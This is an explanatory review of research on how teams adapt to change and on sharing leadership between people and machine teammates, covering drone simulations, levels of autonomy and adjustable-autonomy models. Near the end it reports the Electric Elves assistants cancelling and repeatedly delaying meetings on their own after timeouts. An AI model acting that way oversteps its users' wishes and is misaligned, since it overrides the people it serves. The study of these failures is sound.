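The estimated probability that a team was using a workaround was 28 percent when the link had failed completely and about 50 percent ten aircraft later. The rate then levelled off, and the average team used a workaround for just under 10 of the last 20 aircraft. Teams that had been accurate before the fault were not significantly more likely to adapt to it. The number of aircraft for which a team used a workaround correlated modestly (0.28) with its accuracy after the change.

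The problem was difficult partly because Charlie was missing a number that Bravo thought had gone through, and Alpha, the person in charge, could not directly see what Bravo had sent or what Charlie had received. The team could not recover unless Charlie said something. Salas and colleagues recommend closed-loop communication, in which the receiver acknowledges a message and the sender checks that it arrived as intended. This would probably have exposed the fault early. LePine had trained the teams in the most efficient routine, which was to send each figure without waiting for a request.

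However, hesitation was not necessarily a mistake. As LePine points out, keeping the old routine would have been better if the fault had been temporary, and the students could not have known that it wasn't. *An Integrative Model of Team Adaptation* (LePine, 1998), a dissertation with 141 teams, found that failure to adapt was common and harmful, and that teams were more likely to adapt to an abrupt change than to a gradual one. A link that fails suddenly is easier to diagnose than one that occasionally loses a message.

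The experiments also showed who adapted. In the 2003 study, teams performed better after the change if their members had higher cognitive ability, a stronger drive to achieve and more openness to experience, and also if they were less dependable. The advantage came through how effectively they rearranged their roles. None of these traits explained performance before the change, so a manager who selected people for their results in routine work could easily miss them. (The finding about dependability may sound odd, but dependable people might be slower to abandon a procedure they have learned.)

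In the 2005 study, teams with difficult goals were especially unlikely to adapt if their members cared a lot about appearing competent, and especially likely to adapt if their members wanted to learn. Leaders typically set goals, and the same goal could apparently help one team adapt and hinder another, depending on the members' attitudes.

The two articles may report on many of the same teams as the dissertation, which compared abrupt with gradual change, so the three sets of results may not be fully independent. The articles' samples of 73 and 64 teams add up to 137, close to the dissertation's 141.

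### Training by disruption

In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared the two views more directly by testing three ways of training people to fly a simulated drone together. Procedural training was the traditional approach. Cross-training taught members their teammates' tasks and responsibilities to build shared knowledge. Perturbation training restricted how members could interact while they were learning the task, so they had to find new ways to coordinate.

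For the search team, procedural training might mean rehearsing the standard sequence of reports until it ran smoothly. In cross-training, the medic would spend a session at the dispatcher's console. In perturbation training, an instructor might cut the radio between medic and dispatcher during a practice search, so that they had to find another way to pass on a sighting.

In the experiment, 26 teams each flew nine missions. Three were critical missions that tested how well the team could adapt to novel situations. The researchers measured performance, response time to novel events, and shared knowledge. According to ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, the teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others in two of the three critical missions. Nancy Cooke, one of the researchers, found this somewhat surprising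 given how common cross-training was.

The result favours practice in coordinating over instruction in one another's jobs, at least for this task. However, it is based on an average of fewer than nine teams per method, and perturbation training had no significant advantage in one of the three critical missions. Knowledge could also explain the result, because a team that has lost a radio link in training has learned that links can fail and that a third person can relay a message, which is what LePine's teams needed to work out. Perturbation training may also have made disruption itself familiar. Georganta's finding that earlier exposure to change improved the adaptation process fits either explanation.

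*Training adaptive teams* recommends perturbation training in simulators, because an instructor can stage disturbances there and teams can apply the experience in real situations. Researchers have since used perturbations to test teams that include an agent.

### From the laboratory to working teams

The meta-analysis *Team adaptation in context* (Christian, Christian and colleagues, 2017) found that, across studies, both team processes and team cognition were positively related to performance after a change. Team processes are what members do together, such as planning and coordinating, while team cognition includes their shared mental models. In LePine's 2005 study, teams adapted more when they were better at planning, coordinating their actions, and managing relations between members.

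These associations offer some support to both schools but don't decide between them. Christian and colleagues also found that the link between processes and performance varied with the kind of change. *Team Adaptation in Context* illustrates how different these changes can be by contrasting a move to a novel environment with downsizing. Evidence about how teams adapt to a broken communication link may therefore be a poor guide to how they adapt to losing a member.

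Laboratory teams also have little shared history. LePine's students worked together for three hours on a task with a solution designed by the experimenter, and the best team in each condition won $60. They had no old quarrels, no reputations to protect, and no reason to worry about working together the following week. Such experiments can hardly show how years of claiming and granting leadership affect a team's response to a crisis, or whether people would speak up as readily if a mistake could kill someone or end a career. Georganta and colleagues argue that laboratory findings generalise fairly well across different areas of psychology. This offers some reassurance about the effects that experiments have measured, but not about effects that take years to develop.

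Field studies show that teams also adapt by changing who does what. LePine's task left this out because his software fixed who measured what and his instructions gave the final decision to Alpha. *Event Characteristics and Team Adaptation in Extreme Contexts* cites research on missions in Antarctica, where leaders helped their teams adapt to both predicted and unexpected changes by changing who oversaw the coordination of particular activities. On offshore oil platforms, an open and flexible work structure helped teams adapt by encouraging members to help solve problems.

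## Experiments on machine teammates when conditions change

The simulated drone from the perturbation-training experiment also became the main testbed for machine teammates. In a project for the US Office of Naval Research between 2011 and 2016, researchers gave the pilot's role to software and had it work with two people. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) found that software that flew the drone well when its teammates were simple computer programs did much worse with human teammates.

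### How the aircraft team works

A team of three flies missions of up to 40 minutes, usually with 11 or 12 ground targets to photograph. The navigator plans the route and relays speed and altitude limits. The pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. The team members communicate by typed messages.

The navigator, pilot and photographer must work together to photograph a target. Suppose the next target is a bridge. The navigator tells the pilot where it is and that the aircraft must stay below 3,000 feet. The pilot and the photographer then agree on 2,000 feet, which suits the camera. Once the photographer has a good picture, she tells the other two, and the pilot can fly on. Cooke and colleagues call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback. A pilot who never hears that the picture is good may keep circling the bridge, and one who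 learns the altitude limit late may have to negotiate twice.

The coordination score mentioned earlier comes from the timing of these three exchanges:

κ = (t_F − t_I) / (t_F − t_N)

Here t_I, t_N and t_F are the times of information, negotiation and feedback for one target. If they happen at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, the score is 90/30, or 3. If the pilot and photographer instead negotiate at 0 seconds and the navigator's information arrives at 60, the score is 30/90, or about 0.33. As long as feedback comes last, a score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation. A team can keep that order at every target even if its timing varies widely.

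Good teams also learn to send information before anyone asks for it, which researchers call pushing, as opposed to pulling, or asking for it. Lyons and colleagues note that human teams whose members volunteer information generally do better. Cooke and colleagues observed 20 all-human teams over five missions and found that status updates became more frequent, while questions about other members' status tended to decline.

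The experimenters test how a team copes with change by introducing what they call roadblocks, such as adding a target during the mission, disguising a target as a hazard, or blocking messages between two members. Blocking messages was a poor test in those 20 teams because people who communicate by text are used to waiting for a reply, so the break went largely unnoticed.

### A software pilot

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent with ACT-R, a computer model of how people perceive, remember and act. The agent had 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read its teammates' messages, flew the aircraft between targets and wrote replies. It could handle misspellings but not the full variety of ordinary English, so Cooke and colleagues gave its human teammates a template for wording their messages, which meant the people had adapted to the machine before the experiment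 began.

The agent was a competent pilot. It averaged 889 points out of 1,000 in 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two roles. Novice human pilots in the later experiment averaged about 765.

That experiment had 30 teams. The pilot was the agent in ten teams, a novice in another ten, and an experimenter who knew the task well in the rest. The experimenter followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right moment. The novice pilots and all the navigators and photographers were recruited participants, 70 in total. Each team flew five missions.

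| Average result | Agent as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams started each mission with 1,000 points and lost them for alarms, warnings, missed targets and slow photography. Target processing efficiency measures how quickly a team gets a good photograph once the aircraft reaches the target area.

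Teams with an expert pilot had significantly higher mission scores than the others, and the kind of pilot accounted for about 45 percent of the variation between teams. Scores for teams with the agent as pilot did not differ significantly from those of novice teams (p = 0.18). With ten teams of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, though Cooke and colleagues describe the two as performing equally well. Teams with the agent processed targets significantly more slowly than novice teams, which were slower than expert teams.

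The agent's own score fell from 889 in the test runs to 608 with people, partly because the agent was unreliable. In four missions it stopped responding even though its teammates had sent well-formed messages on time, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. Its scores also varied about three times as much as those of novice pilots.

The remaining problem was communication. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the agent's teams requested more information than they volunteered and that their coordination never matured. The counts don't fit this conclusion perfectly. The agent's teams gave the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, but they also asked the fewest questions about other members' status, averaging 5.5 in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. Novice teams went from 14.2 questions to 7.4, and expert teams from 17.9 to 12.7. Members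 of the human teams apparently asked a lot at first and gradually learned what their teammates would need, while the agent's teams communicated less from the start and did not change.

### Responses to roadblocks

The expert's teams were also the best at overcoming roadblocks, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. Their odds of success were 4.2 times those of novice teams. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if novice teams overcame half of their roadblocks, for example, the expert's teams would overcome about 81 percent.

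The agent's teams had 0.144 times the expert teams' odds of success. This works out to 0.6 times the novice teams' odds, or a success rate of about 38 percent in the same illustration. The difference between agent and novice teams was not statistically significant. Both groups encountered fewer roadblocks than the expert teams because a roadblock appeared only when the aircraft reached a certain point in the mission.

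The expert pilot did not outrank the navigator or the photographer. But the pilot asked for a target's details at the right time and passed them on, which meant gathering information and monitoring progress, both leadership functions in the sense that Zaccaro and colleagues describe. Two novices became part of a much better team as a result. Cooke and colleagues suggest that an agent that did the same could help train people. Their own agent could fly and answer messages, but it did not perform these leadership functions.

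### Expectations about a software pilot

People may also behave differently simply because they think a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues had tested this beforehand, in the experiment with 20 all-human teams. The pilot sat in a separate room, and the researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the teams that the pilot was software.

Mission scores were almost identical: 256 for teams told that the pilot was software and 259 for the other teams. Teammates of the supposed software pilot liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions (696 compared with 511), though the overall difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret the additional suggestions as a wish to control the automation.

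A later analysis found that teams led to believe the pilot was software processed targets less efficiently and planned less. Teammates' expectations could therefore explain some of the agent's trouble in the main experiment. It is hard to say how much, because 90 percent of the deceived participants said afterwards that they had suspected the pilot was human, although they may have realized this only when asked.

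### Entropy as a measure of flexibility

Researchers have also tried to measure how readily a team reorganises itself. One measure is entropy, which summarises how evenly a team spreads its time over its possible states:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time the team spends in state i, and the result is in bits. Suppose an aircraft team has four states: the navigator, the pilot, the photographer, or nobody is typing. If each state takes up a quarter of the time, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits, the highest possible value with four states.

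If nobody is typing 70 percent of the time and each of the three members types 10 percent of the time, silence contributes 0.7 × 0.515, or about 0.36 bits, and each member's typing contributes 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.33 bits. The total is about 1.36 bits. A team that stayed in one state the whole time would score zero.

In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) used entropy to measure how much teams reorganised three layers of the aircraft system: the messages between members, the controls, and the movement of the aircraft. As conditions changed, expert teams reorganised every layer more than novice teams or teams with the agent did, and they adapted to the most roadblocks. Novice teams reorganised their controls and the aircraft's movement more than their messages.

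*Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* explains that the layers belong together because people and equipment both have to change what they do when technology fails. A navigator's message about a new target achieves nothing if the pilot flies on as before.

More entropy is not always better, though. The formula does not account for the order of events. A team that cycled from navigator to pilot to photographer to silence would score the full 2 bits despite being completely predictable. A team whose members typed at random would also score 2 bits. A low score is also ambiguous, because it could come from a team stuck in a failing routine or from an efficient one that has no reason to change.

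Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, cites an analysis of coordination patterns in which very rigid and very flexible teams performed worse than teams in between. The best teams were metastable, meaning their coordination stayed between fixed repetition and disorder. In the aircraft experiment, teams with the agent were rigid, novice teams were unstable, and expert teams were metastable. This is compatible with the expert teams having high entropy, since a team can move in an orderly way between many different arrangements.

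These findings don't show that flexibility caused the expert teams' success. Flying to an unexpected target requires new messages and new control settings, so overcoming a roadblock may itself raise entropy. The expert pilots also differed from the agent in many ways besides flexibility.

Grimm and colleagues describe the same design as Cooke and colleagues, with ten teams for each kind of pilot. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also compares three team configurations. These publications appear to analyze the same 30 teams, so their number can make the evidence look broader than it is.

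### Training for an agent's failures

The researchers later studied failures of the equipment or the agent, which disrupt the team itself in a way that a new target does not. This time a hidden experimenter played the agent, a method known as Wizard of Oz, so that the "agent" could fail in the same way for every team.

The teams in Lematta's thesis flew ten missions and faced two kinds of failure. In an automation failure, a display might show the wrong information about the next target. In an autonomy failure, the supposed agent went wrong. As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, so practice evidently helped them detect a faulty display but not handle a faulty teammate.

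Lematta counted messages that were new for a team, either in their content or in the combination of people who received them. Teams generally sent more of these messages in missions that introduced a new kind of failure. High-performing teams sent more than middle-performing ones, which supports the idea that trying new ways of interacting helps a team cope. Lematta had also expected high-performing teams to send more than low-performing ones, but did not report such a difference. Some struggling teams may also try many new messages because nothing else has worked.

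Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested two ways of preparing people for these failures. Thirty teams of three, each with a researcher acting as the agent, received coordination training, trust calibration training or control training. They then flew missions in which both the displays and the agent could fail.

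Coordination training relied on entrainment, the tendency of one member's timing to spread to the rest of the team. During training, one member exchanged information at the right moments, and the researchers looked for a lasting effect on the others. The expert pilot in the earlier experiment had done much the same, but this training came before the missions. Trust calibration training emphasised the agent's shortcomings so that people would not expect too much of it.

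Teams with coordination training pushed more information relative to what they pulled, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. Teams with calibration training reported trust that declined less over time, but performed no better than the control teams. Knowing that an agent may fail seems to make people less disappointed when it does, but it doesn't help the navigator decide whom to message next.

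The result fits the finding that human teams benefited more from practising under perturbation than from learning each other's jobs. The experiment had an average of ten teams per method, and a person simulated the agent in every team. It shows that training can change how people respond to a failing teammate, but a real agent may fail in ways the experimenters did not think to script.

### Who adapts to whom

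In the aircraft experiments, the people did most of the adapting. They learned the message template and, according to Lematta's account of the research, also picked up the agent's bad habits. The agent did not anticipate its teammates' needs, and they seemed to stop anticipating its needs and each other's.

Lematta compares this with an experiment in which people exchanged resources with an agent in a simulated hospital scheduling task, and shared less when the agent was less cooperative. Sharing resources is simpler than holding a conversation, but in both cases people became worse partners when the agent was a poor one. An agent's weakness can therefore spread to the rest of the team, just as the expert pilot's good timing did.

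It is hard to tell from a team's score which member adapted. In *Adaptation in Human-Autonomy Teamwork*, Sycara, Hughes and colleagues (2020) therefore paired participants with different partners in a cooperative task. If a participant behaves differently with each new partner while the partners don't change, the participant is the one adapting. The researchers also collected online ratings of how similar the teams' movements looked, and used them to place each team's behaviour on a kind of map.

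Teams did better when they included the members who adapted most. Performance also depended on the combination of partners, not only on each person's skill. Sycara and colleagues presented this work on individual participants as a first step toward adaptive agents, and experiments on human-agent teams were still under way. The results therefore don't yet show that an adaptable machine would help a team in the same way. They do suggest testing whether an agent plays differently with a cautious partner than with a hasty one, and whether doing so improves the pair's results.

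Adaptation could also go wrong when both sides change at once. If the drone agent in the earthquake search learns to send shorter messages because the dispatcher is busy, while the dispatcher learns to wait for longer ones, each is adjusting to how the other used to behave. A team needs to keep some habits fixed so that it can adapt the others around them, which is another reason to doubt that the most flexible team is always the best.

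### Experiments since 2025

The deficits of the aircraft teams did not appear in every study, even before 2025. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams with several mixtures of people and AI in a simulated emergency-response task. The mixed teams scored higher and had better situational awareness than the all-human teams. Members' impressions of how well they thought together did not predict how well they performed. A machine teammate can evidently help when its task suits it, so the aircraft results should not be generalized to all human-autonomy teams.

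Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found the opposite in virtual reality. Three people steered a spacecraft back to Earth through a series of rings. One controlled the thrust, one turned the craft left and right, and one tilted it up and down, and each saw only part of the view. In 12 teams, the thrust pilot was "Alice", an expert experimenter presented as an advanced AI. In the other 10, it was an ordinary participant who had never done the task.

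Although Alice was an expert, her teams passed through significantly fewer rings (p = 0.0001). The difference was significant on intermediate and hard courses (p = 0.027 and 0.049) but not on easy ones. Participants came to rate Alice more highly for leadership, helpfulness and trust, but their teams still performed worse.

Alice's teammates also spoke less and made many more control movements than people in all-human teams. Qin and colleagues suggest that they were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. Too little conversation cannot fully explain the gap, because it was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to talk. No AI was actually involved, so the limits of AI technology cannot explain the gap either.

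Qin and colleagues ran the all-human teams and Alice's teams in separate phases with different participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They had also trained the experimenter to behave consistently in every trial, and a person who does that may adapt less to teammates than an ordinary participant would. Alice's teams might have done worse because of the AI label, her consistent behavior, or both.

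A separate experiment makes it harder to attribute poorer performance to the label alone. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, participants who thought their third teammate was artificial did worse overall than those who thought it was human, but significantly better on the hardest task. This reverses the pattern in the spacecraft study, so it is still unclear whether a machine teammate becomes more of a burden as the work gets harder.

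*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) examined a situation closer to the earthquake search. A mission commander, a safety officer and a navigator had three minutes in each trial to search a burning virtual building for victims. The commander made the decisions. In some trials the navigator was a researcher posing as a participant, and in others it was a robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. Every team worked with both kinds of navigator. The article reports 22 teams in one place and 21 in another.

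Teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot, which was not a significant difference. But coordinating took longer with the robot. Teams stood still to discuss what to do for about 6 seconds, compared with 1 second with the human. Commanders also trusted the robot less, although both navigators offered the same information.

Spenceley and Mehta also recorded the brain activity of the commander and safety officer. At some recording sites, the two people's brain signals were slightly more synchronised when the navigator was a robot, and teams with higher synchrony found fewer victims. Spenceley and Mehta suggest that the two may have been focused on the same problem instead of dividing the work, although researchers often take synchrony as a sign of good cooperation. The differences were tiny, for example 0.373 compared with 0.382 on a scale from 0 to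 1, and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. The longer pauses are much better evidence that the teams worked differently.

Their navigator, human or robot, gave directions only when somebody asked, "Navigator, do you have any suggestions?" This kept the comparison fair, but it also ruled out offering information unprompted, which the 2016 agent did badly. The robot could not, for example, warn the commander about a blocked corridor unless somebody asked.

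Language models have removed some of that agent's limitations. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as its partner. Teams with an agent produced 50 percent more ads per worker than teams of two people, with better text but worse images. If "worker" means only people, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people.

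Participants delegated 17 percent more work to agents than to human partners, and they sent more messages about the task and fewer social ones. Unlike the aircraft teams, they did not communicate in sparse, repetitive exchanges, and nobody needed a template to be understood. But the partners worked in pairs on a task that stayed the same, so the agent never had to detect that a plan had failed or tell two people different things at the right time.

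It is therefore unclear how much of the old coordination deficit persists. The newer studies in which teams lost speed or fluency used people posing as machines. They show that a team can work less smoothly when its members believe a teammate is a machine, a problem that better software may not fix. They cannot show whether a current agent would still wait to be asked when a new target appears.

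## Models for dividing and passing leadership between people and machines

In most experiments with machine teammates, researchers fixed the machine's role before the mission started. A team in the field needs rules about which decisions the machine makes and when a decision should pass between person and machine. The simplest rules set a fixed division of work. Others let control shift between people and machines during a mission, and a few let them work out between themselves who leads.

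### Fixed divisions

Under a fixed division, each leadership function goes to one member and stays there. *Fostering Human-Agent Team Leadership by Leveraging Human Teaming Principles* (Flathmann, Schelble and McNeese, 2021) groups these functions into managing resources and handling information. The framework is meant to guide people who lead human-agent teams, but it can also serve as a checklist of functions an agent might take over from a leader.

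In the earthquake search, the drone agent could manage most of the equipment, because it tracks the charge of every battery and can recall a drone before its battery runs out. It could also handle much of the information, since the drones' sightings reach it first. Managing people would be harder for it. The agent can calculate how long the medic has been on her feet, but it may not detect that her radio reports have become curt, which the dispatcher would notice at once.

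Engineers often build human-autonomy teams with a static hierarchy that settles in advance who has authority over which tasks. In *Engineering Shared Leadership for Human and Autonomy Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, More (2025) argues that such fixed divisions harm collaboration and performance when conditions change. Suppose only the dispatcher may assign sectors and her radio fails. The agent can see where the medic should go but isn't allowed to send her there.

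### Levels of autonomy

A designer can divide a single decision between a person and a machine instead of giving a whole function to one of them. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, use a well-known scale with ten levels of autonomy. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

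Rebensky and colleagues tested four of these arrangements with 41 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves along different routes through desert towns and photographed soldiers, each of whom had to be labeled friendly, neutral or enemy. At the end of a five-minute mission, the participant had to choose the route with no enemies for a supply convoy.

In the manual condition, the participant labelled every photograph. In the advice condition, the participant first saw a message such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY" but still had to select the label. In the consent condition, the drone selected the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone labelled and filed the photograph, and the participant could correct the label afterwards. Despite its name, this condition is level 7 on the scale, because the drone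 acts before anyone can object. Every participant completed a mission in each condition, in varying order. In each mission the drones overlooked two targets, and in all but the manual condition they mislabelled two others.

| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
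| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets with consent or veto than with manual or advice, roughly one more per mission, and reported less stress and workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these three measures.

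Rebensky and colleagues nevertheless prefer consent, mainly because participants caught the fewest of the drones' mistakes with veto. Participants left more labelling mistakes uncorrected as autonomy rose, and with veto they also found the fewest of the targets the drones had overlooked. People who only have to check a machine's work may stop checking it. The results for wrong routes follow the same pattern, but consent and veto differ by only one participant.

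Advice reduced neither stress nor workload, and participants rated it less effective than having no help with the labels. One participant, who still had to check each picture, complained that "it still feels like manual". Yet this was the only condition in which nobody sent the convoy down the wrong road. Looking at every photograph may have helped people understand the town better, though a difference of four errors to none is weak evidence for that.

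Participants also took the most photographs themselves when given advice, which Rebensky and colleagues treat as a sign of distrust. The overall effect of autonomy on trust was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers had removed six people as outliers on the trust measures.

The scale is incomplete as a model of leadership because it describes what a computer may do by itself and has no level for telling a person what to do. An agent that moves its own drones and reports afterwards is at level 7 but leads no one. An agent that suggests where to send the medic is only at level 4, although it has more influence over people. In the experiment, the drones took over the labelling, but the participant still chose the convoy's route.

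### Who holds the switch

A level of automation that suits a quiet period may be wrong minutes later, so designers let either the machine (adaptive automation) or a person (adaptable automation) change it. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, use "adjustable autonomy" for changes that either the user orders or the system makes, and treat "adaptive automation" as a synonym.

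A machine needs something to trigger the change. The trigger can be an event, such as a second sighting while the dispatcher is still dealing with the first, or it can be performance. Rehabilitation robots, for example, give a patient's arm more or less help depending on how well the exercise is going. Some systems try to infer fatigue or engagement from the electrical activity of the brain or muscles.

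The change does not have to be all or nothing. Farhadi and colleagues give a common formula for machines that a person and a computer steer together, such as robotic arms:

u = (1 − α) u_person + α u_machine

Here u is the command that the arm receives, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user commands a speed of 8 centimetres per second and the computer, which has detected a cup in the way, commands 4. The arm moves at 7 centimetres per second if α is 0.25 and at 5 if α is 0.75. An adaptive system might raise α when its estimate of what the user is reaching for becomes more certain, or when the arm gets close to an obstacle.

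Blending a person's and a machine's inputs works for speeds and forces, but not for most of a leader's decisions. If one input is "go to the school" and the other is "go to the warehouse", averaging them would send the medic to a place between the two. Either the person or the machine has to make the choice, so it matters who decides which of them has control.

The argument for letting the machine decide when to transfer control is that people who need help may be too busy to ask for it. Rebensky and colleagues cite a simulation in which operators controlling four vehicles had workloads above acceptable limits for most of the mission, particularly when they had to communicate. They also review research in which operators neglected to monitor their agents when unrelated work piled up. People under a heavy load may also rely on automation they don't trust, so leaving the decision to a person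 doesn't guarantee that it will be carefully considered.

Farhadi and colleagues put the person in charge, at least for critical decisions and unpredictable settings, because machines often lack common sense and a grasp of human values. They also want to preserve accountability and the user's feeling of being in control. They warn that a system that often overrides people without clear justification will frustrate them and lose their trust. The physiological triggers are also unreliable, because signals from the brain and muscles are noisy and vary between people and within the same person. A system could mistake concentration for fatigue and take a decision away from the person best placed to make it.

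These findings come from different tasks, so they don't show which of the two designs is better. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give the same people the same mission with each kind of switch, and include moments when the machine misreads them. The arguments do suggest a compromise in which the agent may start a change and the dispatcher may refuse or reverse it, much as senior doctors in the trauma unit could take back the lead. But a dispatcher who is too busy to start a change may also be too busy to refuse one, and the agent then has to decide how long to wait for her.

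### How long to wait for an answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) treats the division of decisions between agents and people as a planning problem. Earlier systems typically chose once, either letting the agent decide or handing the decision to a person and waiting. The person may never see the request, and everyone on the team who depends on the answer is held up. An agent that always decides for itself avoids this delay but makes worse decisions.

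They propose a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps set out beforehand. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides itself if the human hasn't answered. A strategy can also include a step called D, which changes the team's schedule to allow more time for the decision. In the search, D might mean ordering the drones to hover before committing to a direction.

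To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of how good each member's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to answer, what delay costs the team, and what a change of schedule costs and gains. For the strategy of asking a person and taking over at time T, the expected value is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_person − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_agent − W(T)]

Q is the quality of a decision and W(t) is the penalty for waiting t minutes. The integral covers the cases where the person answers in time, and p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t. The last term covers the cases where the person doesn't, which have probability S(T).

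Suppose the drone agent has found signs of life in the south and asks the dispatcher whether to break off the northern sweep. Her decision would be worth 10 and the agent's 6, because she knows things about the town that it doesn't. She takes 2.5 minutes to answer on average, a rate of 0.4 answers per minute. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.2t² from the decision's value, so each minute of delay does more harm than the one before.

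After t minutes of silence, the agent can compare the benefit of waiting slightly longer with the penalty for doing so. The benefit is the chance of an answer multiplied by how much better that answer would be, or 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6 per minute. The penalty is rising at 0.4t per minute, the derivative of 0.2t². (The 0.4 appears in both calculations by coincidence.) The agent should therefore wait as long as 1.6 exceeds 0.4t, and take over at 4 minutes. Setting the derivative of EU(T) to zero gives the same time.

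By then the dispatcher will have answered in about 80 percent of cases. The strategy has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 6 if the agent decides at once and 7.5 if it waits for her indefinitely.

If the dispatcher is busier and takes ten minutes to answer on average (a rate of 0.1 per minute), with everything else unchanged, the benefit of waiting falls to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per minute. The agent should then take over after only 1 minute.

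| When the agent takes over | Expected value if she answers in 2.5 minutes on average | Expected value if she answers in 10 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After 1 minute | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| After 4 minutes | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Never | 7.5 | −30.0 |

In this model, the slow dispatcher gets less time to answer than the quick one, because each minute of waiting is less likely to produce an answer. The table also shows the danger of a fixed time limit. A four-minute limit is ideal for the quick dispatcher, but with the slow one it is worse than not asking at all.

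Whether the agent should take over also depends on how the penalty for waiting changes over time. If the penalty were a steady 1 point per minute, the quick dispatcher's 1.6 would always exceed it, and the agent should never take over. If it were a steady 2 points, the agent should act at once. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has handed over control has no reason to take it back if the penalty for each further minute does not grow and the chance of an answer stays the same.

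They also worked out when changing the schedule does more good than harm. For the kind of fast-rising penalties they studied, a change helped most when the person was neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. Someone who answers promptly doesn't need the extra time, and someone who hardly ever answers won't use it.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and someone has to decide that the dispatcher's judgement is worth 10 and the agent's 6. In a rescue, these numbers represent lives. Whoever sets them before the mission largely decides who will lead it.

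### Software agents in a research office

Scerri and colleagues turned to this model after a simpler one produced embarrassing results. Their institute at the University of Southern California ran a system called Electric Elves, which gave each member of a research group a software assistant named Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user to give talks and ordered lunch.

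At first, Friday learned from examples when to act and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its examples. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly following a rule that ignored the inconvenience to everyone else.

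The replacement planned ahead using a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. For each meeting, it considered 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and whether the meeting had already been moved. These differences mattered because users at their desks answered in five minutes on average, but those who received the question on a handheld device took an hour.

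For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated value was 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then taking over, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher value than deciding alone.

As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of situations in which Friday asked a person rose and then fell. Friday needed a person most when the penalty was moderate, because it could reschedule without asking when the penalty was low and confidently rule out rescheduling when the penalty was very high.

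Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and an assistant usually made at least half of those delays by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters.

The assistants also took on a small leadership task, helping to choose who would present at research meetings. Each Friday assistant submitted a bid saying whether its user was able and willing to speak, and an auctioneer agent or the human team leader picked the winner. The agent decided five of the seven auctions, and the leader stepped in for exceptional cases, such as a first-time visitor. One winning bid described the speaker as willing but not able to present.

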